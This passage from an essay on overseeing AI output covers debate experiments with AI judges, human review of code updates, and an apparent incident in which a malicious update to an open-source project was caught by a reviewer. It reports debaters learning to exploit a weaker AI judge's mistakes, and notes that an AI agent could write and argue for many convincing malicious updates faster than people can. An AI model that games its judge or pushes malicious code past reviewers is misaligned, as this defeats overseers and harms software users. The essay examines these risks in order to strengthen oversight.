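AI judges did not clearly benefit from debate either. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's and more room to reduce it. Carro and colleagues also mention an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the same problem that arises when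 models are trained on human approval.

Claude nevertheless helped Demir, who asked it about code that contained the malware whether or not anyone admitted it. In the lie-detection experiments, the AI had only a person's statement. An AI judge is likely to be more useful when it can check documents, code or logs for contradictions than when it has to decide whether a story sounds true. It may still miss things that a similar model wrote, so its approval isn't fully independent of the system it is checking.

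### What informed people add

Human reviewers are still useful. Without Demir, the maintainer might have accepted the update. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers who had a lot of practice with chatbots recognised AI-written articles almost perfectly. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often than the others, so an organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

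Russell's readers knew how chatbots write, so they could tell who wrote a text but not whether it was true. Demir knew enough about code to see what the update did. Knowledge like Demir's is more useful for overseeing AI output. A cardiologist can reject a fluent but wrong account of a heart scan because she can read the scan herself. An untrained reader could not do that, however much experience they had with chatbots.

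Training could also teach people when to check instead of what to look for. Wash found that people investigate an email well once it occurs to them that it might be phishing. With a rule that somebody must run every update from a new contributor, the check happens even if nobody is suspicious. The rule would also have spared Demir some doubt, because he could have pointed to the test result instead of arguing with two strangers about whether he had been unfair.

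Human review is less reliable protection when an attacker can make many attempts. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Even if reviewers catch 90% of malicious updates, which is optimistic, an attacker who tries 20 projects, each with its own reviewer, has an 88% chance of getting at least one update accepted. An AI agent can write 20 convincing updates and argue for each of them much faster than a person can, while most of the reviewers are volunteers with other jobs.

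Organisations could pay for more reviewers, or focus their existing ones on the decisions where mistakes would do the most damage. AISI (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so that less depends on anyone's judgment. Free software has no single owner who could arrange this for every project. The EU AI Act requires organisations to assign a competent person to oversee a high-risk system, but nobody had assigned Demir to look at myNetwork.
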